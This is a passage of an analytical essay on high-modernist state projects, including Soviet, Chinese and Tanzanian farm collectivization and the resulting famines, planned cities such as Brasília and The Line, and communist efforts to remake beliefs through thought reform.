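Singapore's flat owners can complain to a member of parliament about losses from the quotas. Villagers in the Soviet Union, China and Tanzania had much less chance to object when their governments reorganized farming, and far more of them suffered as a result. All three governments misunderstood the farms they were changing, and all three used force, so each case seems to support both the explanation that planners lacked local knowledge and the explanation that their power was unaccountable. The differences between the cases are more informative. The Soviet and Chinese governments took grain from hungry people, while Tanzania's did not.

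### Giant farms without coercion

American and Soviet agricultural engineers both wanted to run farms like factories, and Scott describes how they visited and admired one another in the 1920s. Many of the Soviets visited Thomas Campbell's 95,000-acre wheat farm in Montana, which had started in 1918 with $2 million that the banker J. P. Morgan helped to raise. Campbell thought farming was about 90 percent engineering. A drought in the second year and the end of government price support in the third cost Morgan $1 million. The farm struggled on until Campbell died in 1966, but it never proved to be more efficient than a family farm.

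In December 1928, three Americans spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room planning a Soviet wheat farm of some 500,000 acres. They set up the farm near Rostov-on-Don, where it grew a lot of wheat in its early years but was an economic failure. Scott thinks this was mostly because the plan was not designed for any particular soil, climate, roads or workers. British officials and a British company made a similar mistake after the Second World War in Tanganyika, now mainland Tanzania. After a nine-week survey, much of it from the air, they planned to clear three million acres for peanuts. By 1950 they had cleared less than a tenth of the land and harvested fewer nuts than they had sown.

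These schemes are good evidence for the knowledge explanation, because they failed even though their planners did not have to force unwilling peasants onto the land. They also show that the damage can be limited. Investors and taxpayers lost money in Montana and Tanganyika, but the people living nearby did not depend on either scheme for food.

### Grain and deaths in the Soviet Union

In 1928 Stalin defended large farms as a way to grow more grain. The state also had to obtain the grain, and that year it was paying peasants only a fifth of the market price. When they held their crops back, the government sent the police. Scott concludes that this conflict led to the decision to force everyone onto collective farms, and he finds that historians who disagree about most other things agree that the main purpose was to secure the grain. Officials could collect grain much more easily from one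 large farm than from hundreds of households, each with its own hiding places.

Officials based the total quota on what the state needed and an unreliable estimate of the harvest, then divided it among provinces, districts and farms. A farm that met its quota could expect a higher one the next year. According to Bernstein's *Stalinism, Famine, and Chinese Peasants*, meeting the quota whatever the conditions became the "first commandment" for rural officials.

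Planners often ignored local conditions, as Scott's theory predicts. In 1930 a visiting official complained that twelve agronomists in the Urals had spent twenty days in their offices planning a commune that did not exist. Elsewhere, planners divided 80,000 hectares into 32 equal squares, one per farm, without checking where the villages, rivers and swamps were. Another farm had orders to plough up the meadows that fed its livestock. Peasants who were about to lose their animals to the collective often ate or neglected them. Markevich and colleagues report that horse numbers fell by 42 percent and cattle numbers by 40 percent between 1929 and 1932. The farms lost pulling power and manure, and villagers lost the animals they would normally have eaten in a bad year.

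Scholars disagree about why the famine of 1932–33 killed so many people, especially Ukrainians. The economic historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft, who estimate 5.5 to 6.5 million deaths in all, point to a fall in Soviet grain production in 1932. They think Ukraine suffered more because it was a major farming region and had bad weather, and they see no bias against Ukrainians as such.

Markevich and colleagues reject this account, beginning with the food supply. The state took 4.2 million tons of grain from Ukraine in 1932, down from 7.3 million tons the year before. But the harvest had fallen so far that rural people kept only about 0.5 kilograms per person per day, including seed, when they needed about 0.78. If the state had taken nothing, they would have had just over 1 kilogram. Ukraine could also have fed its own towns and left everyone with 0.79 kilograms, and the other Soviet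 republics grew enough to manage without Ukrainian grain. A surplus of 0.01 kilograms is very thin, but the standard of need is generous because it allows for heavy work.

Harvest size alone does not explain which provinces had the highest death rates in the Soviet famine. Among provinces that grew the same amount per head, those with more ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates. The estimated death rate was 51 per 1,000 people higher in an entirely Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians, while the normal death rate was about 21 per 1,000. Among provinces with the same share of Ukrainians, a bigger harvest did not clearly reduce deaths. The link with ethnicity also held among Ukrainians living in Russia and Belarus, but not among other minorities or in the tsarist famine of 1892.

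Grain quotas seem to account for many of the famine deaths in Ukraine. The state took a share of the crop 18 percentage points higher from an entirely Ukrainian province than from one with no Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues estimate that this difference explains 57 percent of these deaths, and that anti-Ukrainian bias of every kind explains 92 percent.

Nobody recorded deaths by ethnic group, so the 92 percent figure is an estimate based on comparing places, and any other disadvantage that affected Ukrainian areas only in those years would inflate it. Historians have found no order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians. The study also leaves out Kazakhstan, where 1 to 1.5 million people died, because there are no reliable figures. But the same pattern appears among districts within a single province. As early as 1928, the published plan projected higher output from Ukrainian areas than from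 other areas with the same past harvests.

The harvest still mattered, because if Ukraine had grown as much in 1932 as in 1931, the state could have taken its 4.2 million tons without causing a famine. The economist Natalya Naumenko, one of Markevich's co-authors, argued in 2021 that collectivization itself caused the fall in the harvest. According to Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine*, she found that the weather did not predict how far Ukrainian harvests fell, and that more people died in districts with more collective farms. Her argument is partly by elimination, and the later joint study points out that her data could not separate famine deaths from ordinary ones. But it fits what Scott reports about the planning and what happened to the livestock.

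Missing knowledge can help explain the bad harvest, but not what officials did afterwards. Villages that missed their quotas could lose their other food as well. Reports of starvation had reached Moscow after the 1931 harvest, but Stalin treated such news as a sign of disloyalty. In August 1932 he wrote to a deputy that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the quotas. When the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov told him that peasants along the Don were close to starving, Stalin replied that the peasants were sabotaging the state.

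Collectivization served the state's purposes tolerably well. Scott calls it "a qualified success" as a way to take grain and control the countryside. It supplied enough grain to advance industrialization and broke up the village communes through which peasants had organized resistance. Scott puts the state's share of the 1931 harvest at about 63 percent. This looks too high, since the reconstructed figures for Ukraine give about 43 percent, but even 43 percent is an enormous share to take from people with so little to spare.

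The collective farms were much less successful at producing food. For half a century, yields of many crops stayed at or below the levels of the 1920s. The farms did reasonably well with wheat and other grains, which need little attention between sowing and harvest. They did badly with fruit, vegetables and eggs, most of which came from members' tiny private plots. Scott's example is the raspberry, which needs the right soil, yearly pruning and several careful pickings, and spoils within days. The knowledge explanation predicts this contrast, but people also had more reason to work hard on their own plots than for the collective. Scott himself lists the foot-dragging of unfree workers as one of the main reasons the farms failed.

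### Why China's richer regions starved

The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward killed between 16.5 and 45 million people from 1959 to 1961. By then the Chinese state controlled how villagers grew, stored and cooked their food, and it stopped them from moving elsewhere. The grain harvest fell by 15 percent in 1959, and the famine was deadliest the following spring.

China's countryside as a whole still had enough food after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, according to *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). About 2,330 calories a day remained for each rural person. The paper estimates that people needed an average of about 1,870 for heavy work and healthy growth, and about 800 to stay alive. A famine on this scale was possible only because some places had far less food than the average.

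During China's Great Leap famine, provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates, although there was no such link in ordinary years. Because officials had exaggerated harvests, Meng and colleagues used weather, soil, land area and rural population to estimate how much each province grew. They also found in the 1990 census that counties with better growing conditions had fewer survivors born around the time of the famine than their populations would suggest.

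One explanation is how the state set grain quotas. It tried to take nearly everything above what peasants needed, so it took a larger share from productive regions. It also fixed each quota in advance, using harvest figures that were usually at least two years old, and did not lower it when the harvest was poor.

An example with invented numbers shows how grain quotas could starve the better farmers. Suppose two regions have equal populations, and each person needs 100 units of grain. The state sets quotas that should leave each person 135 units, and then both regions lose 15 percent of their crop.

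| Units per head | Rich region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 150 |
| Quota | 165 | 15 |
| Actual harvest | 255 | 127.5 |
| Left to eat | 90 | 112.5 |

The rich region starves even though it grew twice as much as the poor one. A 15 percent loss reduces its harvest by 45 units, which is more than its safety margin of 35, while the poor region loses only 22.5. With the same loss and margin, any region that expected more than about 233 units would go hungry. Yet the two regions together keep an average of 101.25 units, which is enough for everyone. The state could have collected the same total and left each person 101.25 units by taking about 154 from the rich region and 26 from the poor one, but it would have needed to know the size of both harvests in time.

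Meng and colleagues estimate that this mechanism explains 32 to 43 percent of the deaths. Their calculation leaves out differences within provinces, which may account for some of the rest. Political zeal mattered too, and they cite another study that attributes about 16 percent of the deaths to it. But zeal does not explain why productive provinces suffered more, because their leaders were, if anything, less zealous than leaders elsewhere.

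Leaders in Beijing faced something like the problem Hayek described, with too many facts changing too quickly. Checking a harvest could take more than a year, and about seven men made nearly all the quota decisions. Their use of power made this worse. In 1957 a political purge removed many of the officials who could have projected the next harvests. Mao cut the top committee's meetings from twice a week to six times a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised concerns about a possible famine, but the government did not respond systematically until the following summer.

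Local leaders also had reasons to lie. They could report a small harvest to keep more grain in the village, or a large one to win promotion. A fixed quota reduced what they gained by lying, so the rigid system was partly a sensible answer to mistrust. But the mistrust existed because the state claimed almost everything that farmers grew beyond their needs. Mao himself had warned party members in 1957 not to repeat "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain.

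After the famine the government kept much the same system but cut its share of the harvest from almost 30 percent in 1960 to about 10 percent by 1965. Grain per head in China later fell by 5 to 10 percent several times without another famine. China's rulers still did not face elections and probably had poor information, but peasants now had enough grain left to survive an official mistake. The comparison is imperfect because no later drop was as large as the one in 1959, and the government had also abandoned its most extreme policies.

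### Why China's harvest fell

The quota system explains how a bad harvest killed people but not why the harvest was so bad. *China's Great Leap* (An, Li and Yang 2001) attributes 51.7 percent of the fall in output to hunger, because the state took so much grain that peasants were too weak to grow the next crop properly. Another 28.6 percent came from moving workers and other resources out of farming. In 1958 alone, the government recruited 16.4 million rural people to work in the cities. Communal dining accounts for 17.5 percent and bad weather for 16.2 percent, while greater use of modern farm inputs offset 15.8 percent. Peasants' loss of the right to leave a collective, which the economist Justin Lin had blamed, seems to have mattered little.

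These figures are less exact than they look. In the 2001 version, taking grain and moving resources together explain about 80 percent of the fall. *The Great Leap Forward* (Li and Yang 2005) puts the share due to such policies at 61 percent. The large role of hunger is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the countryside had enough food on average. Both findings can hold if hunger was worst in the most productive regions, where each exhausted worker would have reduced the country's grain output the most.

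An and colleagues trace these policies to a mistaken belief that large collective farms would be far more productive than small ones. Harvests grew between 1953 and 1957 while the Party was collectivizing the land, which seemed to confirm this belief, as did the inflated reports of 1958. As Scott would expect, the leaders did not know which methods would work, but their own power had helped to cause that ignorance.

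### Tanzania's villages

At independence in 1961, about 11 million of Tanganyika's 12 million rural people lived in scattered homes. In 1962 Nyerere told parliament that tractors and the promised schools and health care could reach them only if they lived in villages. By 1967 he also hoped that communal villages would prevent a class of rich farmers from emerging and hiring their poorer neighbours. Scott describes the village programme as mainly a development and welfare project, unlike Stalin's war for grain.

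Nyerere believed that ujamaa would restore the sharing and common work of traditional African families. Spalding (1996), in *The Tanzanian peasant and Ujamaa*, argues that he misread the past. In her account, most families made their own decisions and could often leave a village after a quarrel and clear land elsewhere. People were fairly equal mainly because simple tools and unreliable rain kept anyone from becoming rich. She is generalizing about dozens of very different societies, as she admits, and some of them had powerful chiefs. But if she is roughly right, Nyerere was asking many peasants to adopt a way of life that he thought they already valued.

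Most rural Tanzanians did not move to ujamaa villages when President Julius Nyerere asked them to. *Village land politics and the legacy of ujamaa* (Greco, 2016) reports that people remember 1974 as the year of forced operations. Officials and militiamen took families and their belongings to the new sites by lorry, and in some districts they burned or demolished the old houses so that nobody could return. Many people lost their land without compensation.

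Farming suffered, and Tanzania had to import large amounts of grain in 1974 and 1975. Drought and higher oil prices struck at about the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much of the shortage resettlement caused. Farmers had traditionally coped with unreliable rain by planting several crops in the hope that some would survive, and by moving to new land when they needed to. Resettlement made both harder, because families had to live in large villages far from their old fields. Scott judges the programme an economic and ecological failure, and says its designers paid almost no attention to what farmers and herders knew.

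The government delivered many of the services it promised. The number of children in primary school more than doubled between 1974 and 1980, though the state later struggled to pay for its schools and clinics. It probably could not have reached so many families so quickly if they had stayed scattered, but that does not show it had to move them by force or into such large villages.

Resettlement also led to decades of land disputes, and it left village assemblies that people still use. The assemblies give residents some of the say in local affairs that officials denied them when they created the villages. All adult residents belong to their village's assembly, which meets every three months and can veto some decisions. In 2014 Greco watched young herders speak up at these meetings and record them on their phones for neighbours who could not come. But the central government can still cancel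 a village's registration, and it threatened to do so when residents of one village opposed the sale of a state farm.

### What ignorance, power and ideals each explain

The planners' ignorance was the main cause of the poor farming. Planners made similar mistakes in Montana, the Urals and Tanganyika, under very different governments, and their large farms did worse than they expected each time. Force made the results worse, because people who had lost their land and animals had little reason to work hard and could not safely correct their superiors.

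The deaths were mostly due to the governments' power, though ignorance played a larger part in China than in the Soviet Union. Up to two fifths of the deaths in the Chinese famine may have come from quotas that were not adjusted for a bad harvest. A government with prompt and honest reports could have avoided many of these deaths without giving up its aims. In the Soviet Union, Stalin heard about the hunger and kept taking grain, so better reports would probably have saved fewer people there.

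Even so, Tanzania shows that unaccountable power is not enough to cause a famine. Its one-party government forced millions of people to move and damaged their farming, but it did not seize their food to pay for factories, and it bought grain abroad when the harvests failed. Soviet and Chinese leaders wanted to pay for rapid industrialization with grain, and they had enough power that peasants could not refuse.

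It is harder to say how much the ideal of a communal life contributed. The Soviet government could have taken grain without abolishing family farms, and had done so during the civil war. When that policy led to revolts and helped cause a famine in 1921, Lenin let peasants trade again. Stalin could have done the same, but he did not, partly because he believed that individual farming led back to capitalism. But the official ideal cannot explain why Ukrainians died at such high rates, since Bolshevik doctrine held that all ethnic groups were equal. Markevich and colleagues suggest a more practical motive, which is that Ukrainians were the largest group on the best grain land and had strongly resisted collectivization.

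In China, the effect of communal dining comes closest to showing how much the collective ideal itself reduced output. An and colleagues attribute 17.5 percent of the fall in output to communal dining, which is substantial but less than they attribute to taking grain or moving resources to industry. The ideal may not account for all of that 17.5 percent, because the mess halls also let officials control who ate.

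The ideal mattered most in Tanzania, where the state had the least to gain from the peasants' crops and Nyerere sincerely believed village life was better for them. But his officials largely gave up on communal farming once they began moving peasants by force. A 1975 law recognized villages that had no communal production. Nyerere had wanted neighbours to work the land together, but most of the people his government moved kept farming as separate families, living closer to one another and often further from their fields.

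## Whether planned cities failed their residents

A bad harvest made a collective farm's failure obvious. Planned cities are harder to judge, because people can be healthy, safe and well paid in a city they dislike. Le Corbusier, a Swiss-born French architect active from about 1920 to 1960, did more than any other architect to shape such cities. He saw only one of his city plans built, at Chandigarh in India. But he wrote up the principles of CIAM, an international congress of modern architects, and planners in many countries followed them.

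### Happiness by calculation

Le Corbusier was responding to real misery. During the nineteenth century London grew from 860,000 people to 4.2 million, and disease spread through the tenements of Europe's big cities. The anthropologist James Holston, in *The Modernist City* (1989), explains that CIAM, the international congress of modernist architects, blamed private landowners, whose rights made it almost impossible to plan a whole city. CIAM wanted the state to be able to take any land a plan required, at a price that excluded speculative value. Planners would then distribute housing, schools and parks regardless of residents' wealth.

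CIAM divided city life into four functions: housing, work, recreation and traffic. Each district would have one function, and fast roads would connect the districts. Le Corbusier called for "the death of the street" because he thought mixing pedestrians with vehicles made walking unpleasant and slowed traffic. Separating functions also made planning easier. If roads only carry cars, planners can compare them by speed and cost, but they have no such measure for a street where people also trade, play and gossip.

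He planned homes the same way, by working out how much air, heat, light and floor space a person needs. He started from 14 square metres per person and calculated that 10 would be enough if residents cooked and did their laundry communally. Factories would make doors, windows and screws in standard sizes. Human happiness, he wrote, "already exists expressed in terms of numbers". He expected people to embrace the plan once they understood it, and he saw no reason to consult them first.

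Scott accepts that Le Corbusier's city would have been far healthier than the slums, but he points out that someone cooking for friends is doing more than preparing food. The health standards themselves are still reasonable, because enough air and light is useful in almost any life and a state that guarantees them imposes very little. Le Corbusier's mistake was to treat these minimums as nearly all that people want from a home.

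### Jane Jacobs's street

The American writer and activist Jane Jacobs attacked this way of planning in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). One of her examples was a new housing project in East Harlem, where the tenants despised the neat rectangular lawn. Officials had forced some of them out of their old homes, and they now lived among strangers, with nowhere to buy a newspaper or a cup of coffee and nobody to lend them fifty cents.

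Jacobs thought that mixing homes, shops and workplaces brings people onto the street at different hours. A restaurant in an office district such as Wall Street has to earn almost all its money between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. If people also live nearby, it can stay open into the evening. Its customers then walk past more specialized shops, which might not survive on office workers alone.

A street with people on it at all hours is also safer, because shopkeepers, customers and residents at their windows notice what is happening. Jacobs once watched from her Manhattan window as a man seemed to be coaxing a girl of eight or nine to go with him. Before she could decide whether to step in, the butcher's wife, the owner of the delicatessen, two men from a bar, a fruit seller and a laundryman had come out to watch. The man turned out to be the girl's father, so the incident is good evidence that neighbours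 were paying attention, but not that they prevented a crime.

People who keep meeting on errands also come to trust one another a little without becoming friends. When Jacobs expected a late visitor, she left her key with the delicatessen's owner, who kept a drawer for his neighbours' keys. A public office could not easily offer this service, because it depends on years of small encounters. Jacobs thought that short blocks and a dense population made such encounters more likely. She also wanted buildings of different ages, because a business that earns little can afford the rent in an old one.

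Jacobs's evidence comes mostly from close observation of neighbourhoods that were already lively, such as Boston's North End, so it cannot show how often a mixed street becomes noisy or dangerous instead. Her argument also fits less neatly than Scott suggests with his claim that planners lack practical knowledge. He reports that many of her views have become working assumptions among planners. They can write short blocks and mixed uses into a zoning code, although they cannot specify which shopkeeper people will trust with their keys.

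### Brasília

Brasília, Brazil's new capital, followed CIAM's principles more completely than any other city. The state owned the whole site, so the planner Lúcio Costa and the architect Oscar Niemeyer had no landowners to bargain with. Costa drew two crossing highways, neither with traffic lights, and put government offices along one and housing along the other.

Most of the housing was in large blocks called *superquadras*. Holanda and Ribeiro (2015) describe a typical one as a square 240 metres across, with about eleven six-storey buildings on pillars and 2,500 to 3,500 residents. Each had a nursery and a primary school, and groups of four shared a secondary school, a cinema and a social club. Costa's 1957 plan accepted that some superquadras would be more comfortable than others. He thought the layout would offset these differences and keep the classes from separating.

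Many of the residents Holston interviewed in Brasília around 1980 complained that the city had no crowds, usually explaining that it "lacks street corners". One engineer from the northeast had been used to walking to a corner bar whenever he wanted news or company. In Brasília he practically had to visit friends at home to see them, and he thought people were less willing to meet that way, so he saw fewer people. The first residents invented a mock disease, *brasilite* or "Brasília-itis", to describe how they felt without the conversations and flirtations of outdoor life. Holston mostly interviewed people who had grown up with busy streets, so their complaints may be weaker evidence of how the city suits those born there.

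Residents also changed the city. Costa had designed the local shops to open onto the gardens of the superquadras, with their backs to the road for deliveries. The first shopkeepers and customers turned the delivery side into the shop front, and soon there were signs, window-shoppers and people chatting on the pavement. Officials then designed the northern half of the city to prevent this. They set the new shops about 25 feet back from the kerb and up a flight of steps, and later built an inward-facing mall that locals called Babylonia. Ignorance may excuse Costa's original design, but these officials had already seen what residents preferred.

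Brasília's planners made no permanent place for the more than 60,000 workers who came to build it. Officials assumed the workers would leave when they finished. Many instead built houses on unoccupied land and organized to demand services and legal title. By 1980, 75 percent of Brasília's people lived in unplanned settlements, while the planned city had reached less than half of its intended population. Scott thinks the squatters succeeded partly because politicians wanted their votes. They had less protection after the army took power in 1964. In 1971 the government moved about 80,000 of them to a site more than 20 kilometres from the centre. It named the new town Ceilândia, after the initials of its Campaign to Eradicate Invasions.

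Many rich people also avoided the superquadras, and built separate houses and private clubs. Oliveira describes the superquadras as the place of the middle class in *Life beyond the plan*. Costa had banned fences around the residential buildings so that classes would mix, but a block of small flats that Oliveira studied in the planned city now stands behind a fence.

### How well people live there

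By most ordinary measures, Brasília is a good place to live. It ranked ninth among more than 5,500 Brazilian municipalities on the United Nations Development Programme's index for 2010, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. It scored 0.824, ahead of São Paulo at 0.805 and Rio de Janeiro at 0.799. In 2024, average income per person in the Federal District, which consists of Brasília and its outlying towns, was about two thirds above the national figure, according to Brazil's statistics office.

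These averages hide large differences within the district. The planned city has good services, but most people in the district live outside it. IPEDF's *Índice de Bem-Estar Urbano para o Distrito Federal*, an index of urban well-being, gives the planned city 0.983 for mobility, where 1 is the best score, but rates some other areas "very bad". Fernandes (1997) asked communities across the district how satisfied they were with local services, and concluded that the infrastructure fell far short of their needs.

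UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, added the planned city of Brasília to its World Heritage List in 1987, 27 years after it opened. The agency listed it as a masterpiece of design, not for the quality of daily life there. The listing may even make the planned city less equal, because heritage rules limit new building. When many people want to live near the ministries, a shortage of flats raises prices and keeps poorer families out. High prices suggest that people want to live there, though they may be paying for a short commute and not for the architecture.

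Brasília's high incomes come more from its status as the capital than from its layout. The federal government pays its senior staff well and would have in any city. A fair test would compare Brasília with a capital that had the same ministries and salaries but ordinary streets, but Brazil has no such city. The government also attracted civil servants with jobs and housing, and those who hated the place could try to go back to Rio, so the people who stayed are probably more contented there than a random group of Brazilians would have been.

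Residents' adaptations also explain some of the city's success. Costa saw this when he returned years later and visited the bus station where the two highways cross. He had imagined an elegant, cosmopolitan centre, but found it full of working people travelling to and from the outlying towns. "They are right, I was the one who was wrong," he said (quoted in Pinto 2011). He added that they had taken over something not designed for them, and that the reality was more beautiful than his dream. The crowd had gathered at the one place in the plan where large numbers of people on foot had to cross paths, much as Jacobs would have predicted.

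### The Line

Saudi Arabia has tried to build an even more ambitious city in the desert. The Line, which Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman announced in 2021, was to be two parallel walls of mirrored skyscrapers, 170 kilometres long, with no cars and about as many residents as New York. It resembles a scheme that Le Corbusier drew for Rio, in which some 90,000 people would have lived in a six-kilometre ribbon of flats under a raised highway. Nobody built Le Corbusier's scheme, and Scott suspects the cost was the reason.

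The Line has run into similar trouble. In March 2025, Il Post's *La città futuristica saudita "The Line" non sarà poi così grandiosa* reported that the project was shrinking because its planners had badly underestimated the cost and time it would take. In June 2026, Lrytas' *Ambicingiausias pasaulio miesto projektas pakibo ant plauko* reported that work would stop for at least four years. Hochwarth's *The Line wird immer kleiner* (2026) reported that the project was still at a standstill in October, citing cost, technology and politics.

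Nobody has moved into The Line, so there is no evidence of whether people would be happy in such a city. The project shows that even an absolute ruler with oil money can fail to build one. It has already harmed members of the Howeitat tribe, whom the authorities evicted to clear land for Neom, the larger development that includes The Line.

The plan also combines ideas from both sides of the older argument. Its promoters promised homes, shops and work within a five-minute walk, which is close to what Jacobs wanted, but they meant to build it all from a single design. A city built that way would have no old buildings with low rents, and its designers would decide where shops could open.

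### Conditions, ideals and taste

Some criticism of Brasília is a matter of taste. Planetizen's *The Legacy of Brasilia* recalls that the French philosopher Simone de Beauvoir visited in the year the city opened and asked, "What possible interest could there be in wandering about?" A family that owns a car and likes trees and quiet might reasonably not want to wander about. Standard blocks of flats need not make people miserable either, since most Singaporeans live in them.

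The loss of the street does practical harm to people who cannot drive. A teenager or an elderly widow in a superquadra depends on other people for many trips that she could make on foot in an older city. Even so, living conditions in the planned city were good, and better than many of its residents could have expected elsewhere. Conditions were worst in the settlements outside it, and the planners share the blame because their plans left out the workers who had to build the city.

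The social ideal failed most clearly. Costa and Niemeyer wanted ministers and drivers to live as neighbours, but Brasília became a city where poor people travel long distances to work near the rich. Architizer's *In Defense of Brasília* admires the city but concedes that it is very segregated by class, and considers this the worst blow to its egalitarian architects. The architects could make the buildings equal, but residents still earned unequal salaries, and the better paid could choose to live elsewhere.

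## Whether a state can remake what people value

Brasília's designers relied on buildings to make people live as equals and mostly didn't try to change their beliefs. Communist governments in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia tried to change beliefs and character directly, in adults as well as children. Whether they could succeed matters for judging all these projects, because a way of life that people hate at first might suit them if they came to value it.

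### The Soviet new man

In the last pages of *Literature and Revolution* (1924), Trotsky, who had led the Red Army in the civil war, described the people he expected communism to produce. Society would take over cooking and child-rearing, which would free women from a "semi-servile condition". People would learn to control their feelings, and then their breathing, circulation and digestion. Eventually the average person would reach "the heights of an Aristotle, a Goethe, or a Marx".

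Trotsky expected people to live in different ways and to form large "parties" around rival theories of education, which would compete by experiment. But he wrote of "man" as if humanity were one person improving himself, when in practice some people would design the experiments and others would undergo them. Nikolai Bukharin, another Bolshevik leader, was blunter about methods, and in 1920 he listed compulsion, from shootings to labour conscription, among the ways to make communist people out of the human material of the capitalist age.

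The Soviet government also used gentler methods. In its first years it made divorce easy, legalized abortion and opened public canteens and nurseries. A few architects designed communal houses, such as the Narkomfin building in Moscow, where people in small flats were to share a kitchen and dining room. Most people who lived communally did so because housing was scarce, with several families sharing one flat and its stove. Russians remember comradeship in these flats less than they remember the quarrels.

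Children could join the Young Pioneers at about ten and the Komsomol, the Party's youth league, at about fourteen. Both mixed sport and outings with political duties, and Komsomol members helped to seize grain and campaigned against religion. Teachers told children to admire Pavlik Morozov, a village boy who had supposedly denounced his father and whose relatives then murdered him in 1932. The moral was that a good child put the state before the family. The historian Catriona Kelly later found little evidence for the official story.

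By then the government was giving up some of its early hopes. It brought back conventional lessons and examinations. In 1936, to raise the birth rate, it banned most abortions and made divorce expensive. In the census of January 1937, after almost twenty years of atheist propaganda and church closures, about 57 percent of people aged 16 and over still said they were religious believers. Admitting this to an official could be dangerous, so the true share was probably higher. Young people were less likely to say they believed, which suggests that the schools and youth leagues had some effect.

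Some people tried hard to become the new Soviet man. The historian Jochen Hellbeck studied diaries from the 1930s, including that of Stepan Podlubny, whose father the authorities had exiled as a kulak. Podlubny hid his origins, joined the Komsomol in Moscow, and used his diary to search himself for traces of his class background. His faith weakened after the police arrested his mother. Such a diary is better evidence of sincere belief than a speech at a meeting, but few people kept one, and those who did were probably unusually introspective.

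### How thought reform worked

The Chinese Communists had a more systematic method for changing adults. The fullest early account is *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, by the American psychiatrist Lifton (1961). He spent seventeen months in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 interviewing 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese intellectuals, most of whom had gone through the programme at universities or special "revolutionary colleges". He thought that thought reform was powerful because it combined force with a moral appeal that attracted many people, and he rejected the popular idea of "brainwashing" as an irresistible, almost magical technique.

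Mao had explained the official theory in 1942 by comparing a man with wrong ideas to a patient with appendicitis, whom a doctor operates on to save his life. The theory held that everyone who had grown up in the old society carried some of its poison and needed treatment. It therefore treated a prisoner who insisted he was innocent like a patient who denied he was ill.

Two of the prisoners Lifton interviewed, whom he calls Dr. Vincent and Father Luca, show how the treatment worked. Vincent was a French doctor who had practised in China for twenty years before spending three and a half years in prison, and Luca was a Catholic missionary. Guards kept both men in chains at first, and cellmates who were also trying to earn their release pressed them day and night to confess. Though seldom alone, both were isolated, and nobody would speak to them as the people they believed they were. When Vincent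 said he was a doctor and not a spy, his captors took this as resistance and increased the pressure.

Both men soon confessed to crimes they had made up. The officials rejected these confessions, so the prisoners tried telling them everything they could remember. Prisoners also had to denounce friends and colleagues, which made them feel guilty and cut them off from their former lives. Many came close to collapse. One spent six weeks thinking of ways to kill himself, and others heard voices.

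Then, often suddenly, the officials became kind. One priest found himself on Christmas Day in a sunny room with no guard, where judges offered him tea and cigarettes and said his treatment had been too harsh. All he had to do was make a really good confession. Lifton thinks this was when many prisoners began to help their captors, because they had seen a way out.

Prisoners then learned to reinterpret real events. A casual remark about how close the Communist armies were became "intelligence", and the man who had made it became a spy. Instructors also used prisoners' own ideals against them. One asked a priest whether he believed that people should serve others. When the priest said yes, the instructor asked who made his bed and swept his floor at the mission. The priest had to admit that a servant did, which hurt because the criticism was partly fair.

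Daily group study connected each such fault to the Marxist account of history, and prisoners who made progress got better conditions and friendlier company. Luca's final confession, after months of invented plots, was two short paragraphs about the "crimes" that officials seem to have chosen for him at the start. The officials could have written it themselves, but they wanted him to believe it.

Chinese intellectuals went through a similar process, usually without chains. A course at a revolutionary college typically lasted six months. Some students went because officials strongly "suggested" it, but others applied because they wanted a career in the new China or hoped to settle their own doubts. When the Party extended the programme to all universities in 1951, Premier Zhou Enlai opened it with a five-hour speech to about three thousand professors and administrators. Professors then confessed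 their errors in public, often before their own students. One law professor addressed the undergraduates as "fellow students" and promised to be their pupil.

### What lasted after release

When Lifton first met the 25 Westerners, often only days after their release, 15 of them openly said they were confused about what they believed. The rest seemed to be either converts or firm opponents. He visited many of them in Europe and America three or four years later and gathered news of others. By then only one of the 25, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, was still a convert. Most of the others were more hostile to Communism than they had been before their arrest.

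The experience still affected Lifton's Western subjects in other ways. Many remained afraid of being completely in someone else's power, and some priests still felt guilty that missionaries might have been agents of imperialism. But the subjects also said they had become more confident with other people and more aware of their feelings. Lifton thinks this was mostly relief at having survived, and compares it to the well-being people report after other kinds of severe stress.

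These results show that prison thought reform rarely produced beliefs that survived a return to the West, but not whether the beliefs would have lasted in China. Vincent reached Hong Kong distrusting the non-Communist world and found that everyone around him questioned what he had learned. For a while he missed the order and certainty of prison. If he had gone instead to a Chinese hospital where all his colleagues had been through the same programme, he would have had much less reason to change his mind again.

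Lifton's Chinese interviews cannot answer that question, because all fifteen people had chosen to leave China or stay away. He calls them "essentially thought reform failures". The refugees in Hong Kong might have told him much the same things whether the programme had won over nine in ten Chinese intellectuals or one in ten. Many were also poor and hoped an American could help them find work or a visa. They tended to recite anti-Communist clichés in their first interviews, and some admitted what had attracted them to Communism only after weeks or months. Lifton spoke no Chinese, and he interviewed eleven of the fifteen through interpreters who were also refugees.

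The Western group is less distorted in this respect. China usually expelled its Western prisoners when international politics made it convenient, whether or not they had reformed, so the group included successes as well as failures. But it was small, and 13 of the 25 were missionaries, who had unusually strong beliefs to begin with. For *Coercive Persuasion*, another study of the period, the researchers sought out Americans whom the Chinese had allegedly "brainwashed" and interviewed them three to five years afterward. That is a good way to learn about the methods, but it cannot show how often they worked.

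Lifton (1968) later wrote that the Chinese intellectuals he met had passed through a series of beliefs and loyalties and could readily give up each one for another. If this was also true of people who stayed in China, the Party may have won converts easily but had trouble keeping them. A student who renounced his father's Confucianism because he was open to change could later turn away from Mao for the same reason.

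### Year Zero in Cambodia

The Khmer Rouge spent less effort persuading adults and instead tried to change people by removing almost everything that had supported their old way of life. After emptying the cities in April 1975, they called the evacuees "new people" and trusted them less than peasants who had lived under the movement during the civil war. They blew up the central bank and never issued the banknotes they had printed. They closed the Buddhist monasteries and forced monks to leave religious life and work in the fields.

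Officials also took over much of family life. In most districts families eventually had to eat in communal halls, and people who cooked or gathered food for themselves risked punishment. Many children lived and worked in groups away from their parents. Officials arranged marriages, sometimes for dozens of couples at once, and expected each couple to promise loyalty to the revolution.

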